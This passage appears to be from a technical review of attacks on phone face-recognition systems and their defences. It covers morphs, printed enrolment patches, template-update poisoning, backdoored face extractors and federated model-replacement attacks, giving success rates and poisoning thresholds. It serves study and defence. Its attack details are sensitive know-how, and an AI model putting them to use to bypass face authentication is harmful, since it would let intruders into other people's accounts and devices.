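The right-hand column is nearer to phone practice, as Android's limit is 0.002%. Its low figures are only partly reassuring, because at that setting the three recognisers accepted only 50% to 61% of genuine comparisons on the web pictures, far too few for a phone. The attacks had an advantage, because the team set the thresholds on varied web pictures but attacked with uniform ones.

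The recogniser that morphs fooled most often, at 66%, also had the best true accept rate at the same threshold, so ordinary accuracy did not show which recogniser was most at risk. The morphs' success rate against it rose to about 77% when the attacker chose an accomplice from the more similar-looking half of the population.

Andrews and colleagues suggest training extractors to place pictures of the same person well within 45 degrees of each other, which would make a stricter threshold practical. Pushing different people further apart does not help, because it only makes it more certain that the midpoint between two people lies 45 degrees from each. They warn that forcing one person's pictures too close together can make an extractor worse at handling new faces.

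An attacker who uses a morph needs an accomplice who is entitled to enrol and a way to submit the finished picture, such as a passport office that accepts printed photographs or an app that lets users upload a portrait. An app that requires a live capture prevents this unless the attacker can also defeat its camera checks. The morphs in this study had ghostly double outlines, and Andrews and colleagues thought a human expert would be unlikely to accept them, but nobody inspects enrolments on a phone.

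### Enrolling in disguise

*UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works in front of a real camera. An insider authorised to enrol wears a printed face patch during registration, which moves the insider's embedding towards the middle of a group of accomplices' embeddings. Afterwards, the insider and the accomplices can all pass under the insider's name without wearing a patch. The study targeted systems with ordinary colour cameras and a shared database, such as those on office doors, and involved no federated training.

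The team simulated the attack on six extractors with two collections of celebrity and news photographs, using 100 insiders from each. They counted an attack as successful if every accomplice matched, whether or not the insider still did. In an earlier trial, though, the patch lowered the insider's scores by only about 0.1. When the attackers knew the extractor, the average success rate was 99% with one accomplice, 87% with two, 52% with four and 11% with ten.

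These results depend on choosing accomplices carefully. In the earlier trial, with one insider and ten randomly chosen accomplices, only 10 of the 45 possible pairs succeeded, and no group of four or more did. The patch was also in a less effective place in that trial. For the main test, the team picked people who resembled both the insider and each other, and the formula for similar faces also supports this choice.

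Printed patches achieved less in a test with 20 volunteers and two commercial recognisers that the attackers could not inspect. One accomplice got in 86% to 87% of the time, two together 41% to 47%, and three or more at most 2%. Bright light of 600 lux reduced success to nearly 10% even for smaller groups. Most of the simulated extractors had a default threshold of 0.24, which leaves geometric room for 17 unrelated people, so the patch was the limiting factor in practice.

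Raising the threshold did not solve the problem without rejecting many legitimate users. On one extractor, groups of more than two accomplices could still succeed at thresholds up to 0.56. Towards the strict end of the range that Wu and colleagues tested, the system accepted only about 60% of its legitimate users. A patch detector designed for general image recognition did little better, as 79% of attacks with one accomplice still worked.

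Wu and colleagues also surveyed 52 people about how they had enrolled in face authentication systems. About 85% said nobody supervised them. Some 48% had taken the picture on the spot, 23% had uploaded one and 29% had done both. The sample is small, but owners of personal phones normally enrol alone.

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack called FIBA. The insider again enrols with a printed pattern on the face, but the attackers also wear the same pattern to get in. The team found that extractors rely heavily on a small part of the face, mainly around the eyes. Covering that area with one pattern gives different wearers similar embeddings. These embeddings are no longer perpendicular, so the limit of $1/t^2$ no longer applies, and the insider needs no pictures of the attackers in advance. Unlike a backdoor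 attack on the extractor's training, FIBA leaves the extractor unchanged.

In simulation at a threshold of 0.35, the pattern worked every time on the extractor the team used to design it. On five other extractors, it worked 92% to nearly 100% of the time when the team designed it with high-quality celebrity portraits, and as little as 52% of the time when they used a poorer collection. A conventional patch, meant to make its wearer look like a normally enrolled insider, worked as little as 0.2% of the time on extractors it wasn't designed on. Using the same pattern at enrolment and at entry makes the attack much easier.

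In the physical tests, five volunteers enrolled as insiders and five others tried to get in, giving 25 pairs. When both steps used a real camera, two commercial services accepted 24 of the 25 pairs, while others accepted 14, 8 and 2. Three access devices with liveness checks accepted between 5 and all 25 pairs, with up to three adjustments of the pattern allowed. When the attackers also wore face masks, every device accepted every pair. A mask hides much of what still distinguishes the wearers, so Chen and colleagues recommend that systems ask users to take masks off. They also tried retraining an extractor to resist the pattern, but its accuracy on normal faces fell, and the protection then faded too.

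On a personal phone, an owner who wants to let friends in can tell them the passcode. A colluding owner has more to gain where a bank, employer or delivery company treats a match as proof that one particular person is present. The owner could pass the checks to open an account, then share or sell access to it. Infrared sensing alone may not stop the pattern, since Chen and colleagues chose their access devices partly for features such as infrared liveness detection. Neither study tested Face ID, which also uses depth, and a flat printed patch may affect a depth sensor differently.

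### Poisoning a template through its updates

Template update lets an outsider attack a template without being present at enrolment. The attacker shows the phone a series of disguised faces, each close enough to the current template to pass. The phone adds each one to the template, which gradually moves towards the attacker's own face.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), worked out how many disguised faces this takes. Their system stored one average embedding $c$ per person, from $n$ enrolled pictures. When a new embedding $x$ was close enough to $c$, the system updated the average:

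$$c' = c + \frac{x - c}{n}$$

They compared two versions. In the first, $n$ stays fixed, so old pictures gradually lose their influence. In the second, $n$ rises by 1 with each picture added, so each new picture has less weight than the one before.

Suppose $n$ is 10, the system accepts anything within a distance of 1, and the attacker's own face lies at a distance of 2. The best attack always presents a face exactly 1 away from the current average, in the attacker's direction. With $n$ fixed, each one moves the average by 0.1. After 10 updates the average has moved by 1, and the attacker can pass without a disguise. If $n$ grows, the same movement takes 19 updates. For an allowed distance $r$ and an attacker at distance $D$, moving the average all the way takes at least

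$$\frac{nD}{r} \;\text{ updates with } n \text{ fixed}, \qquad n\left(e^{D/r} - 1\right) \;\text{ with } n \text{ growing}$$

In the example, these are 20 and about 64. Both numbers rise in proportion to $n$, so a phone that enrols more pictures at the start is harder to poison.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 40 people, using 60 webcam pictures of each and all 1,560 attacker-victim pairs. With $n$ fixed at 10, attackers' own faces passed 10% to 20% of the time after five disguised attempts, up from about 1%. After ten attempts, the rate approached 50% for most victims. Victims noticed little at first, but by the tenth attempt the system was rejecting many of them much more often.

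The recogniser was an older kind that performs far worse than a neural network, and the simulated attacker knew everything about it, including the victim's template. The finding about update thresholds still applies widely. The system required a closer match for updating than for acceptance, and this rule was so strict that most users' own pictures never updated their templates, yet the crafted faces met it every time. A strict update threshold can therefore block legitimate changes without stopping an attacker who knows the threshold. A follow-up paper, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), reported that poisoning also succeeded with several templates per person, other matching methods and a less well-informed attacker.

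### Neural networks and a single photo

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tests the attack on three neural networks. The attacker knows the network and the update rule but has only one photo of the victim and has never seen the template. The disguise is a pair of coloured glasses, which the attacker changes from one attempt to the next. The paper adds the glasses to photographs with software and does not test them in front of a camera.

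The simulation used 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, with 10 enrolled pictures per victim. The system added every face it accepted and never discarded an old one. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The ranges below cover the three networks and include failed attempts.

| How the phone compares a new face | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
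|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of all stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With an average that favours recent pictures | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| With the closest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

The closest-picture rule is so weak because one added picture can match both the victim and the attacker. If that picture lies roughly midway between the two, the attacker's bare face falls within the threshold, however many genuine pictures are enrolled.

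Victims had little reason to become suspicious, because the system kept all their old pictures and still recognised them almost as often as before. In the 2012 tests with $n$ fixed, by contrast, the template moved away from the victim. A phone that never discards pictures may therefore take longer to poison but give its owner less warning.

These success rates probably overstate the danger to a phone. Lovisotto and colleagues set their thresholds where false accepts and false rejects were equally common, at 0.9% to 3.0%. Android's limit for false accepts is at least 450 times as strict. When the attacker designed the glasses using a different network from the one under attack, success after ten attempts fell to 5–30%. Most of those failures occurred because the system never accepted the disguise.

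An attacker whose disguise is accepted can unlock the phone even before the poisoning is complete. Poisoning lets them unlock it later without the disguise. This matters to someone who can pick up the phone often, such as a partner or colleague, and much less to a thief who needs to open it only once.

### Detecting steady movement towards one face

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a test that calculates the direction from the average template to each new picture's embedding. Poisoned pictures all lie towards the attacker, so two in a row give nearly the same direction, while the owner's pictures should scatter more. If the cosine similarity between consecutive directions is too high, the phone removes the additions.

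Honest changes can also shift every picture in the same direction, as a new beard does. The team therefore grouped over a million honest updates by age, pose, facial hair and glasses, and compared each group with the poisoned sequences. With the threshold set so that the test missed poisoned updates at the same rate as it flagged honest ones, the error rate was 5% to 8% overall, depending on the network. For people wearing glasses or sunglasses, it was 11% to 15%.

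At that setting, the test caught more than 99% of attacks at the second attempt, when the system still accepted under 6% of pictures of the attacker's bare face. But with one update a day and an error rate of 7.7%, false alarms would make a phone discard about 28 legitimate updates a year. That is tolerable if the phone drops the picture without notifying anyone, but not if every alarm locks the owner out or alerts a security team.

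The 6% figure comes from a system that compares faces with an average. Under the closest-picture rule, 38% to 61% of attacks succeeded after one attempt, before the test had two pictures to compare. The poisoned sequences also contained no genuine updates. An attacker who waited for the owner to unlock the phone between attempts might avoid two suspicious updates in a row. Comparing each update with several earlier ones could counter this, but the study did not try it.

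### Choosing an update policy

The simplest policy is never to update the template. This stops gradual poisoning completely, though a false enrolment stays in place until someone replaces it. Orrù, in a doctoral thesis on adaptive recognition, writes that updates are meant to handle ageing, expression, pose and lighting, but that they use memory and computing time and may admit impostors. For adults, ageing alone may not justify the risk. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, cite earlier work in which a recogniser trained on pictures of people at 20 still reliably recognised them at 30. Beards and new glasses are a stronger reason to update. Without updates, some owners will have to enrol again, which gives an attacker another opportunity each time.

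A phone can instead update the template only after its user enters the passcode. Lovisotto and colleagues report that Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, works this way. An outsider with coloured glasses can't alter such a template without the passcode. However, owners have to type the passcode more often, and the rule doesn't stop an owner who colludes with the attacker. It can also admit people who mean no harm. Through Face ID's passcode route, for example, a similar-looking sibling who knows the passcode could end up in the template for a while. Face ID's other route needs no passcode, but its additions also expire, so an attacker might have to repeat the attack.

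A third policy limits how far the template may move from the original enrolment. Geometry gives a first estimate of the limit. With a threshold of 60 degrees and an attacker 90 degrees from the owner, the template has to move 30 degrees before the attacker's face passes. For a stranger who is 80 degrees away, it has to move 20 degrees. A limit of 15 degrees would stop both. The developer would have to measure how far templates without bad enrolments move over months and years, because a tight limit also keeps the template from adapting to lasting changes in the owner's face.

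The limit has to apply to each stored picture if the phone uses the closest-picture rule. Suppose the template holds ten identical embeddings of the owner, and the attacker adds one at 45 degrees to them. The average moves by less than 4 degrees, but the attacker's bare face is now 45 degrees from a stored picture and is accepted.

The point from which the phone measures a template's movement also matters. The review *Adversarial Biometric Recognition* (2015) includes a defence against template poisoning, and Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, describes one called template sanitization. It compares the current average with the average several updates earlier. If the template has moved too far, the phone restores the earlier version. If not, the reference point moves forward. This limits how fast the template moves but not how far it moves in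 total, so a patient attacker could still succeed in small steps. Measuring from the original enrolment prevents this, provided the original was genuine. Lovisotto and colleagues object that such a limit would also reject genuine pictures when, for example, a moustache moves them to a new region.

The third policy is harder to use with federated training because, when the extractor changes, the phone needs the original pictures to keep measuring from the original enrolment. For an app that discards those pictures, updating the template only after the user enters a passcode seems more practical.

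### How long a manipulated picture keeps working

A new extractor might also make a manipulated enrolment harmless. The best evidence comes from Fawkes and LowKey, tools that slightly alter people's photos before they post them, so that companies that collect the photos will fail to recognise those people later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested whether this protection lasts.

Their set-up resembles template matching. An unchanged extractor turned the altered photos into stored embeddings, and the system identified each new, unaltered photo by its closest stored embedding. They used pictures of 530 celebrities and repeated each test with 20 different people as the protected user. The tools alter photos to prevent a match, whereas an intruder wants an extra one.

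The tools raised the error rate for protected users from 8% to between 55% and 77% on one older extractor, but the effect depended strongly on the extractor. The first public version of Fawkes worked only against the extractor its developers had used to design it. A later version always caused errors on its own design target and also worked on several established extractors, but it failed on MagFace, a newer one. LowKey still worked on MagFace but failed on an extractor that the team had adapted from CLIP, OpenAI's general image model. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so an extractor that is different enough can defeat a manipulation without being newer.

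Defenders who had the tools did not have to wait for a better extractor. The team ran ordinary photos through Fawkes and LowKey and trained an extractor on the results. With this extractor, protected users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The team also trained detectors that found altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall, meaning that nearly every alarm was correct and nearly every altered photo raised one. A defender who has never seen the attacker's tool could not train a detector this way.

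A single unaltered photo of a protected user was enough to undo much of the protection, because the system compared each new picture with the closest stored one, and new pictures of that user could then match the unaltered photo. In phone unlocking, the same rule helps the intruder, as the attack with coloured glasses showed.

Federated training is not a reliable way to clean up bad enrolments, because each round changes the extractor far less than switching to a different design would. Some manipulations also work well across different extractors. Morphs fooled all three of Andrews and colleagues' recognisers, even though none of the three was used to design them, because a morph looks like both people. The success rate of faces generated from midpoint embeddings fell from 77% to 54% on an unrelated recogniser, while the FIBA pattern usually lost very little of its effect. An ordinary photo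 of the wrong person contains no manipulation that a new extractor could disrupt.

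## Estimating what bad enrolments can do to the shared recogniser

A manipulated template affects one account, but poisoned pictures in the training data can affect every phone through the shared extractor. In central training, outsiders can rarely add such pictures because the company controls the data. Chen and colleagues call backdoor attacks that need altered training data "far from feasible", partly for this reason. Federated training removes much of this obstacle, since anyone who enrols a face on a participating phone supplies training data.

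The best measurements on faces still come from central training, with all the pictures in one place. Federated backdoor experiments have mostly used other tasks, such as sorting pictures into fixed categories. Any estimate for federated face recognition has to combine both sets of results.

### Damage to everyone, to one person or on demand

An attacker may want to lower accuracy for all users, to cause errors for one person or group, or to plant a backdoor.

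General damage is the easiest kind to notice, but a developer's first tests may miss it. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, accidentally produced an extreme case when they added a small pattern to some training pictures and shuffled the names on them. One of the resulting extractors scored about as well as a clean one on seven standard test sets. On an eighth, IJB-B, a same-person comparison outscored a different-person one with a probability of only 0.565, close to guessing. Inside a complete recognition system, the extractor matched more than 99% of pairs of different people, so a phone using it would unlock for almost anyone. The team suspects that the grey borders added during alignment had the same effect as the pattern.

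Errors aimed at one person are harder to find because they barely change the average error rate. If a recogniser always rejects one user in 1,000, the overall false rejection rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes simple changes to a network's weights that make it err only on chosen people.

The geometry of embeddings explains why such an error can be so narrow. Suppose each of a person's pictures has a similarity of 0.8 to their class embedding, and the remaining parts of the pictures' embeddings are unrelated to each other. Two of the pictures then have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If the extractor no longer encodes the direction of that class embedding, only the unrelated parts remain, and the similarity drops to about zero. Other people's embeddings are nearly perpendicular to that direction, so their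 scores barely change. A client that sends a manipulated update could change the extractor in this way, although averaging would weaken the effect. Errors for a whole group could arise similarly if its members' embeddings share a direction, but how well this would work in federated face training is unknown.

A backdoor causes no errors until somebody presents the trigger, so neither accuracy tests nor users' complaints are likely to expose it.

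### Backdoors that need an insider

Le Roux and colleagues tested five extractors, including MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for mobile devices. They started with clean, fully trained versions and continued training them on partly poisoned data. They poisoned the data by picking one identity in the training set, adding a trigger to pictures of other people and relabelling those pictures as the chosen identity. After this training, the extractors produced similar embeddings for everyone who wore the trigger.

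To use this backdoor, an insider enrols wearing the trigger, and accomplices wear it later to match the insider's template. When relabelled pictures made up 5% of the training set, any two people wearing the trigger matched every time, with all five extractors and on all seven test sets.

The damage to ordinary accuracy was too small or too inconsistent to serve as a warning. MobileFaceNet scored 99.6% on LFW when clean and 99.5% with a backdoor. On IJB-B, at a false accept rate of 0.01%, its false rejection rate rose from 15.3% to 20.1% with the backdoor. On the same test, the false rejection rate of another extractor, GhostFaceNetV2, fell from 30.7% to 26.3%, perhaps because the poisoned versions had received extra training.

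Someone who supplies a central dataset can easily relabel pictures of many people, but a phone that has enrolled only its owner offers less scope for this. Le Roux and colleagues also tested an attack closer to the phone's situation, adding the trigger to 30% of the chosen person's own pictures and leaving every name correct. On MobileFaceNet, a small patch worked at most 3.5% of the time, and a faint pattern over the whole face worked 25% to 62% of the time. A mask-like pattern worked every time, but the team based it on FIBA, whose patterns also fool unpoisoned extractors. An attacker with one phone and a small trigger would therefore probably need pictures of many different faces, all enrolled as the same person.

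Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that backdoor methods designed for fixed lists of people work poorly when the recogniser has to handle people it never saw in training, as a phone's must. They trained recognisers to tell 5 to 100 people apart, whereas Le Roux and colleagues used thousands of people and a training method that forces identities further apart, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Voth and Dane's recognisers were poor even without a trigger. In the tests that used sunglasses, a hat and a red square as triggers, they all rejected more than a third of genuine comparisons on LFW at a false match rate of 0.1%, so a developer would probably not have released them.

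Voth and colleagues then designed a training loss to overcome the problem. One part keeps the embeddings of normal pictures stable, and the other trains the model to respond to the trigger. A federated client that runs altered software can use this loss because the training happens on its own device, whereas someone who only supplies pictures to a company cannot choose the company's training loss.

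### Why one trigger rarely matches strangers

A more dangerous backdoor would need no insider, and its trigger would let an attacker match many people who had enrolled normally. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) proposed this, and according to Le Roux and colleagues it worked on Siamese networks, which process two pictures side by side.

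The attack mostly failed on the five modern extractors. Its highest success rate was 15.2%, on one test set, using a pattern that covered the whole face against GhostFaceNetV2, the weakest of the five. Against the same extractor, it succeeded 0.9% of the time on LFW and about 6% on average over the seven sets. Some of those matches were probably ordinary errors, because a clean GhostFaceNetV2 also matched different people 4.4% of the time in the team's full-system test.

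The geometry of embeddings suggests why. Let $u$ be the attacker's embedding and $e$ a random stranger's, both of length 1, and suppose that strangers are spread evenly over all directions in $d$ dimensions. The average of $(u \cdot e)^2$ is then $1/d$. If a share $p$ of strangers had a similarity of at least $t$ to the attacker, they alone would contribute $p\,t^2$ to that average, so

$$p \le \frac{1}{d\,t^2}$$

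With 512 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, no embedding can match more than 0.8% of strangers, regardless of the trigger. To match more, the attacker needs a lower threshold or an extractor that places different people's embeddings closer together. Poisoning might produce such an extractor, but strangers would then also match each other, and ordinary accuracy tests would show it. A system that decides matches with a learned comparison instead of a fixed angle may not have this protection.

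This considerably limits the danger for phone unlocking, because a thief who wears the trigger gains little unless the victim's template also contains it. The accounts most at risk are those where the registered person colludes, as in the attacks on bank and employer systems described earlier. Users who don't collude may also be at risk if the trigger is an everyday object, such as a common style of sunglasses, because they may enrol while wearing it or a template update may add a picture of them in it. No study here tested this case.

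### How small a share is enough

Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poisoned share of MobileFaceNet's training set in steps, using a small patch and relabelled pictures. The last column is calculated from their batch size of 1,024 pictures.

| Poisoned share of pictures | Success across seven test sets | Average poisoned pictures per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 51 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10 |
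| 0.005 | 99.9–100% | 5 |
| 0.001 | 96–99% | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 99.5–100% | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.4–4.2% | 0.1 |

In a set of a million pictures, 500 poisoned ones would be enough to teach the network the trigger, but 100 would not. Le Roux and colleagues attribute this sudden change to the network forgetting what it had learned about the trigger when too many clean batches pass between poisoned ones.

The limit is between 0.0001 and 0.0005 for this extractor, trigger and batch size. It could be different for another combination, so developers shouldn't treat 0.0001 as a safe level. The team advises training on many identities and capping the number of pictures of each.

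### Getting the trigger through the whole system

A face rejected at an earlier step never reaches the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 complete systems from two face detectors, two liveness checks and the five extractors, with a backdoor in at most one network at a time. They calculated the overall success rate by multiplying the rates at which the detector found the face, the liveness check passed it, and the extractor matched it to a different person who also wore the trigger. The table gives averages over the systems.

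| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Passed the liveness check | Matched after passing | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Small patch | 20% | 98% | 20% |
| Extractor | Pattern over the whole face | 76% | 87% | 64% |
| Detector | Small patch | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Detector | Pattern over the whole face | 77% | 99% | 75% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 77% | 48% | 37% |
| None | FIBA pattern | 26% | 96% | 24% |

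The liveness check stopped about four in five patches. Patterns covering the whole face did much better, but they are hard to reproduce on a real person. FIBA, which also uses a patch but needs no poisoned network, did slightly better than the patch backdoor. A backdoor may still have the advantage that its trigger can be smaller and less conspicuous.

The detector backdoors worked because the poisoned detector detected the pattern itself as a face. The clean extractor then compared one copy of the pattern with another. In a federated app where phones jointly train only the extractor, this risk comes from whoever supplied the detector. If phones also train the liveness check together, poisoned clients could attack it too.

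The later version of the study reports a 96% false rejection rate for clean, live faces at one of the liveness checks, but this is almost certainly a labelling error, and 96% is the share of live faces that passed. An earlier version presents the same measure as an acceptance rate and says patches lowered it by 63.9 percentage points, which is possible only if the check normally accepts most faces. If the check really rejected 96% of live faces, the system would turn away nearly every genuine user, and its overall rates would mean little.

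The labels for the extractor have a similar problem. The later version lists its errors on clean faces as false rejections, but the collapsed extractor that matched nearly everyone scores 99.6% on this measure, so the figures must be false matches. On that reading, clean versions of the five extractors wrongly matched 0.7% to 14% of comparisons between different people in these tests. Even the lowest figure is 350 times Android's limit of 0.002%. The overall rates are useful for comparing attacks, but attacks could succeed less often at a phone's much stricter threshold.

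Adding a check on picture quality didn't reliably help. In one system with this check, the overall success rates were 51% for a patch, 45% for the mask pattern and 30% for the whole-face pattern. Without it, the rate for the patch was about 20%. An extra filter cannot by itself let more faces through, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, and the comparison is weak evidence of how much a quality check helps.

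### The sticky-note test

The team also planted a backdoor that responded to a beige sticky note. They photographed the note from 20 angles, added the cut-outs to training faces and trained MobileFaceNet on the result. The backdoor worked every time in digital tests.

Ten volunteers then used real notes in front of a webcam, nine times each over two days. When both pictures came from the same day, about 70% of the attacks got through the whole system, including the liveness check. When they came from different days, the rate fell to around 20%, and the team attributed the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. Covering the edges of the note or drawing on it could also stop the backdoor from working.

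The across-day figure is more relevant to enrolment, because an accomplice may try to get in weeks after the insider enrols. The same-day result also suggests that digital tests can understate the danger, since the liveness check rejected most patches pasted onto faces by software but passed many people holding the physical note. However, the experiment was small, and the note differed from the digital patches.

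### Removing identities that the network learns too quickly

Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a network trained from scratch learned the poisoned identity faster than the genuine ones, probably because a simple trigger is easier to recognise than a face. Their defence, early identity pruning, measures how accurately the network recognises each training identity and removes the one with the highest accuracy every 500 batches, until it has removed ten.

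This removed the poisoned identity for all five extractors, and the attack's success rate fell to zero by about batch 3,000. At least nine of the ten removed identities were not poisoned, but with thousands left, the finished extractors were as accurate as normally trained ones. One line of the published algorithm selects the lowest accuracy when, according to the explanation, it should select the highest, so developers who copy the algorithm should check that line.

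The defence is hard to use in federated training because the server in FedFace has no pictures for measuring how well the extractor recognises each person. It could ask every phone to report its own progress, but an attacker would falsely report slow learning. The server might instead look for phones whose updates shrink unusually fast, since a phone's loss falls to zero once its pictures fit their class embedding. But an honest owner's phone with 20 nearly identical selfies would show the same pattern.

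Another difficulty is that federated designs usually begin with an extractor that already recognises faces well, so most honest identities look "learned" from the first round. Phones also take part at different times, which makes their learning speeds hard to compare. In a system with 1,000 phones, removing ten would exclude 1% of the users' data, while an attacker with more than ten fake phones could survive the pruning. A central developer can use early identity pruning on the public pictures that train the starting extractor. This is worth doing because a backdoor planted there would reach every phone before federated training began.

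Le Roux and colleagues also suggest model pairing, which runs several extractors side by side and looks for inputs on which they disagree. Earlier researchers had shown that it can detect a backdoor linking one attacker to one victim, but Le Roux and colleagues did not test it on their own backdoors. At least one of the extractors must be clean. A federated server could use the starting extractor as the clean one if the pictures used to train it can be trusted. Running two extractors at every unlock would slow a phone and drain its battery, so the server seems a better place for the comparison.

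### Enlarging an update

In central training, a poisoned picture is one example among many, but a federated client can enlarge its whole update, the tactic introduced earlier as model replacement. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) describes how a single client can use this tactic to overwrite the shared model.

The scaling follows from the averaging rule. Let $w_t$ be the current model, $w^*$ the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to have, and $n_m/n$ the weight of the attacker's phone. The attacker submits the update

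$$\Delta_m = \frac{n}{n_m}\,(w^* - w_t)$$

When the server multiplies this by $n_m/n$, the two factors cancel, and the next model is

$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \sum_{k \neq m} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

The sum contains only the honest phones' updates. Late in training, these updates tend to be small or cancel out, so the new model ends up close to $w^*$.

In a round of 100 equally weighted phones, the attacker has to enlarge the change 100 times. An update that large would stand out if the server can examine updates individually, and a limit on update size would weaken the attack. A false image count makes the enlargement less obvious. The phone that claimed 2,000 pictures in the earlier example had just over half the weight, so it would need to enlarge the change only about twofold.

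Sybils, or fake phones, have a similar effect. Ten of them in the same round of 100 can each submit the same change, enlarged only tenfold. A FedFace server could notice if they all enrolled the same face, but an attacker could easily use generated faces to enrol a different one on each phone. This is an inference from FedFace's design, and the attack has not been tested.

### From one poisoned picture to one poisoned phone

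In the earlier example of 1,000 phones with 20 pictures each, one phone holds 0.001 of the data. If all its pictures are poisoned, the poisoned share is twice what was enough in central training. If every phone holds the same number of pictures, one phone's share falls below 0.0005 only when there are more than 2,000 phones, and below 0.0001 only when there are more than 10,000.

Client sampling complicates the comparison because the poison arrives only in some rounds. If each round includes 100 of the 1,000 phones, the attacker's phone takes part about once in ten rounds, with 1% of the weight in that round and none in the others. If forgetting between batches defeated the central attack at a share of 0.0001, forgetting between rounds could defeat a federated attack at a higher share.

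Averaging also works differently from central training. In a central batch, the network adjusts to clean and poisoned pictures at the same time. A poisoned phone trains repeatedly on its own pictures, so its copy of the network may learn the trigger thoroughly, but the server then averages that copy with 99 others, and a hundredth of the change may be too little to create a working backdoor. But honest phones have no pictures that teach the network to ignore the trigger, so small changes might build up over many rounds. An attacker can also avoid much of the dilution by enlarging the update. The figure of 0.0005 therefore can't serve as a threshold for phones, since an attack might fail above it or succeed below it.

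*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what one attacking client can do when it rarely takes part. The server chose 10% of clients per round and the attack lasted 50 rounds, so the attacker's client could expect about five turns. Before each attack, the client simulated how other clients might train and searched for a trigger that worked across all the simulations. The attack's success rate was 70% to 100% in most settings, against 12 defences.

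The selection rate matches the example of 100 phones out of 1,000, but Qin and colleagues tested image classification, not face recognition. They used CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small pictures in fixed categories, where a backdoor only has to push a picture into the wrong category. In face recognition, it has to give two unfamiliar people similar embeddings. Voth and colleagues' results show that an attack that succeeds at the first task can fail at the second. They tried to address this with their own training loss, which a federated attacker might combine with Qin and colleagues' approach, but this remains untested.

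### Whether real deployments are harder to poison

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that laboratory studies exaggerate the danger of poisoning. Experiments often let the attacker control a large share of a small group of clients. Real deployments can have millions of clients, and controlling even a thousandth of them would be expensive. Shejwalkar's team found that under more realistic conditions, simple defences such as limiting the size of updates left attacks with little effect.

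The attacks they studied aimed to lower overall accuracy, so their argument is strongest for general damage, where the attacker has to outweigh the honest clients. It is weaker for backdoors, because honest clients may never train on anything that conflicts with the trigger.

Later studies have only partly met the objection. Qin and colleagues reduced the attacker to one client, but that client still had a 99.5% chance of taking part at least once in 50 rounds. If a server chose 1,000 phones out of a million in each round, any one phone's chance over the same number of rounds would be about 5%. Herath and colleagues gave the attacker two of eight clients, and all eight took part in every round. The attack's success rate rose as they increased the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%.

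The risk therefore depends heavily on the size of the system. A bank with millions of app users is closer to the conditions that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, as long as nobody can register thousands of fake phones. A few hundred office door readers or one company's work phones are closer to laboratory conditions. A large system may also resemble a small one during a pilot, when only a few hundred phones take part. If a backdoor enters the extractor at that stage, later users will receive it even after the system has grown.

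### Natural-looking triggers

Herath and colleagues used black sunglasses as their backdoor trigger. Many backdoor experiments instead use a coloured square in the corner of the picture, which is easy to recognise as tampering. They used an image-editing model to add the sunglasses to photographs of faces, and discarded results with visible faults. The two malicious clients each held 300 edited pictures and labelled them all as showing people with black hair. The whole system had 8,000 training pictures.

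The shared network was trained to identify hair colour, not people. With ordinary federated averaging, it classified the hair as black in 81% of new pictures with added sunglasses in one network design and 92% in another. It often did so even under aggregation rules designed to resist malicious clients. Compared with training on the six honest clients alone, including the malicious clients lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 86.0% to 84.5% in the first design and raised it from 84.3% to 87.0% in the second. Accuracy rose in the second because the malicious clients also contributed useful clean pictures. A server that judges clients by whether they improve accuracy could therefore reward an attacker.

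These rates don't carry over to face recognition, because hair colour has only four possible answers here. Inspecting enrolment pictures would still be difficult, since a phone could reject a picture with a strange coloured square on it but cannot reject everyone who wears glasses.

### When generated faces help and when they poison

Developers also add generated accessories to faces for good reasons, as Apple did with face masks. Herath and colleagues' sunglasses are technically much the same kind of edit, but they have the opposite effect because of how the faces are labelled. The network learns that an accessory is irrelevant to identity when many different people wear it and each keeps their own name, but it can learn to use the accessory as a shortcut if it always appears with the same label.

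Correct names alone do not prevent this, as the tests with triggers on one person's own pictures showed. A developer also has to check whether an object or pattern appears much more often with one identity than with others. This is possible in a central dataset, but nobody can make the comparison directly across phones. An owner who always wears the same unusual glasses can cause the same problem unintentionally. Each phone could add varied glasses and masks to its own pictures before training, which should make the shared extractor less dependent on them. An attacker's phone could skip this step, but the other phones would still provide at least some examples that counter such a trigger.

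Entirely invented people can also be useful training identities, as the rendered faces in Kim and colleagues' simulation were. The same pictures would poison the shared recogniser if someone enrolled several of those people as one person or put a trigger on their faces.

A developer who wants to train on synthetic faces can keep them at the server, with a record of the generator and identity behind each picture. The server can then train on them between federated rounds and remove any that prove faulty. Synthetic faces that arrive through phones have no such record. Even if they don't harm the extractor, they show that at least one "user" may not exist, which is a reason to look for other fake users.

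## Checking enrolment images on the phone

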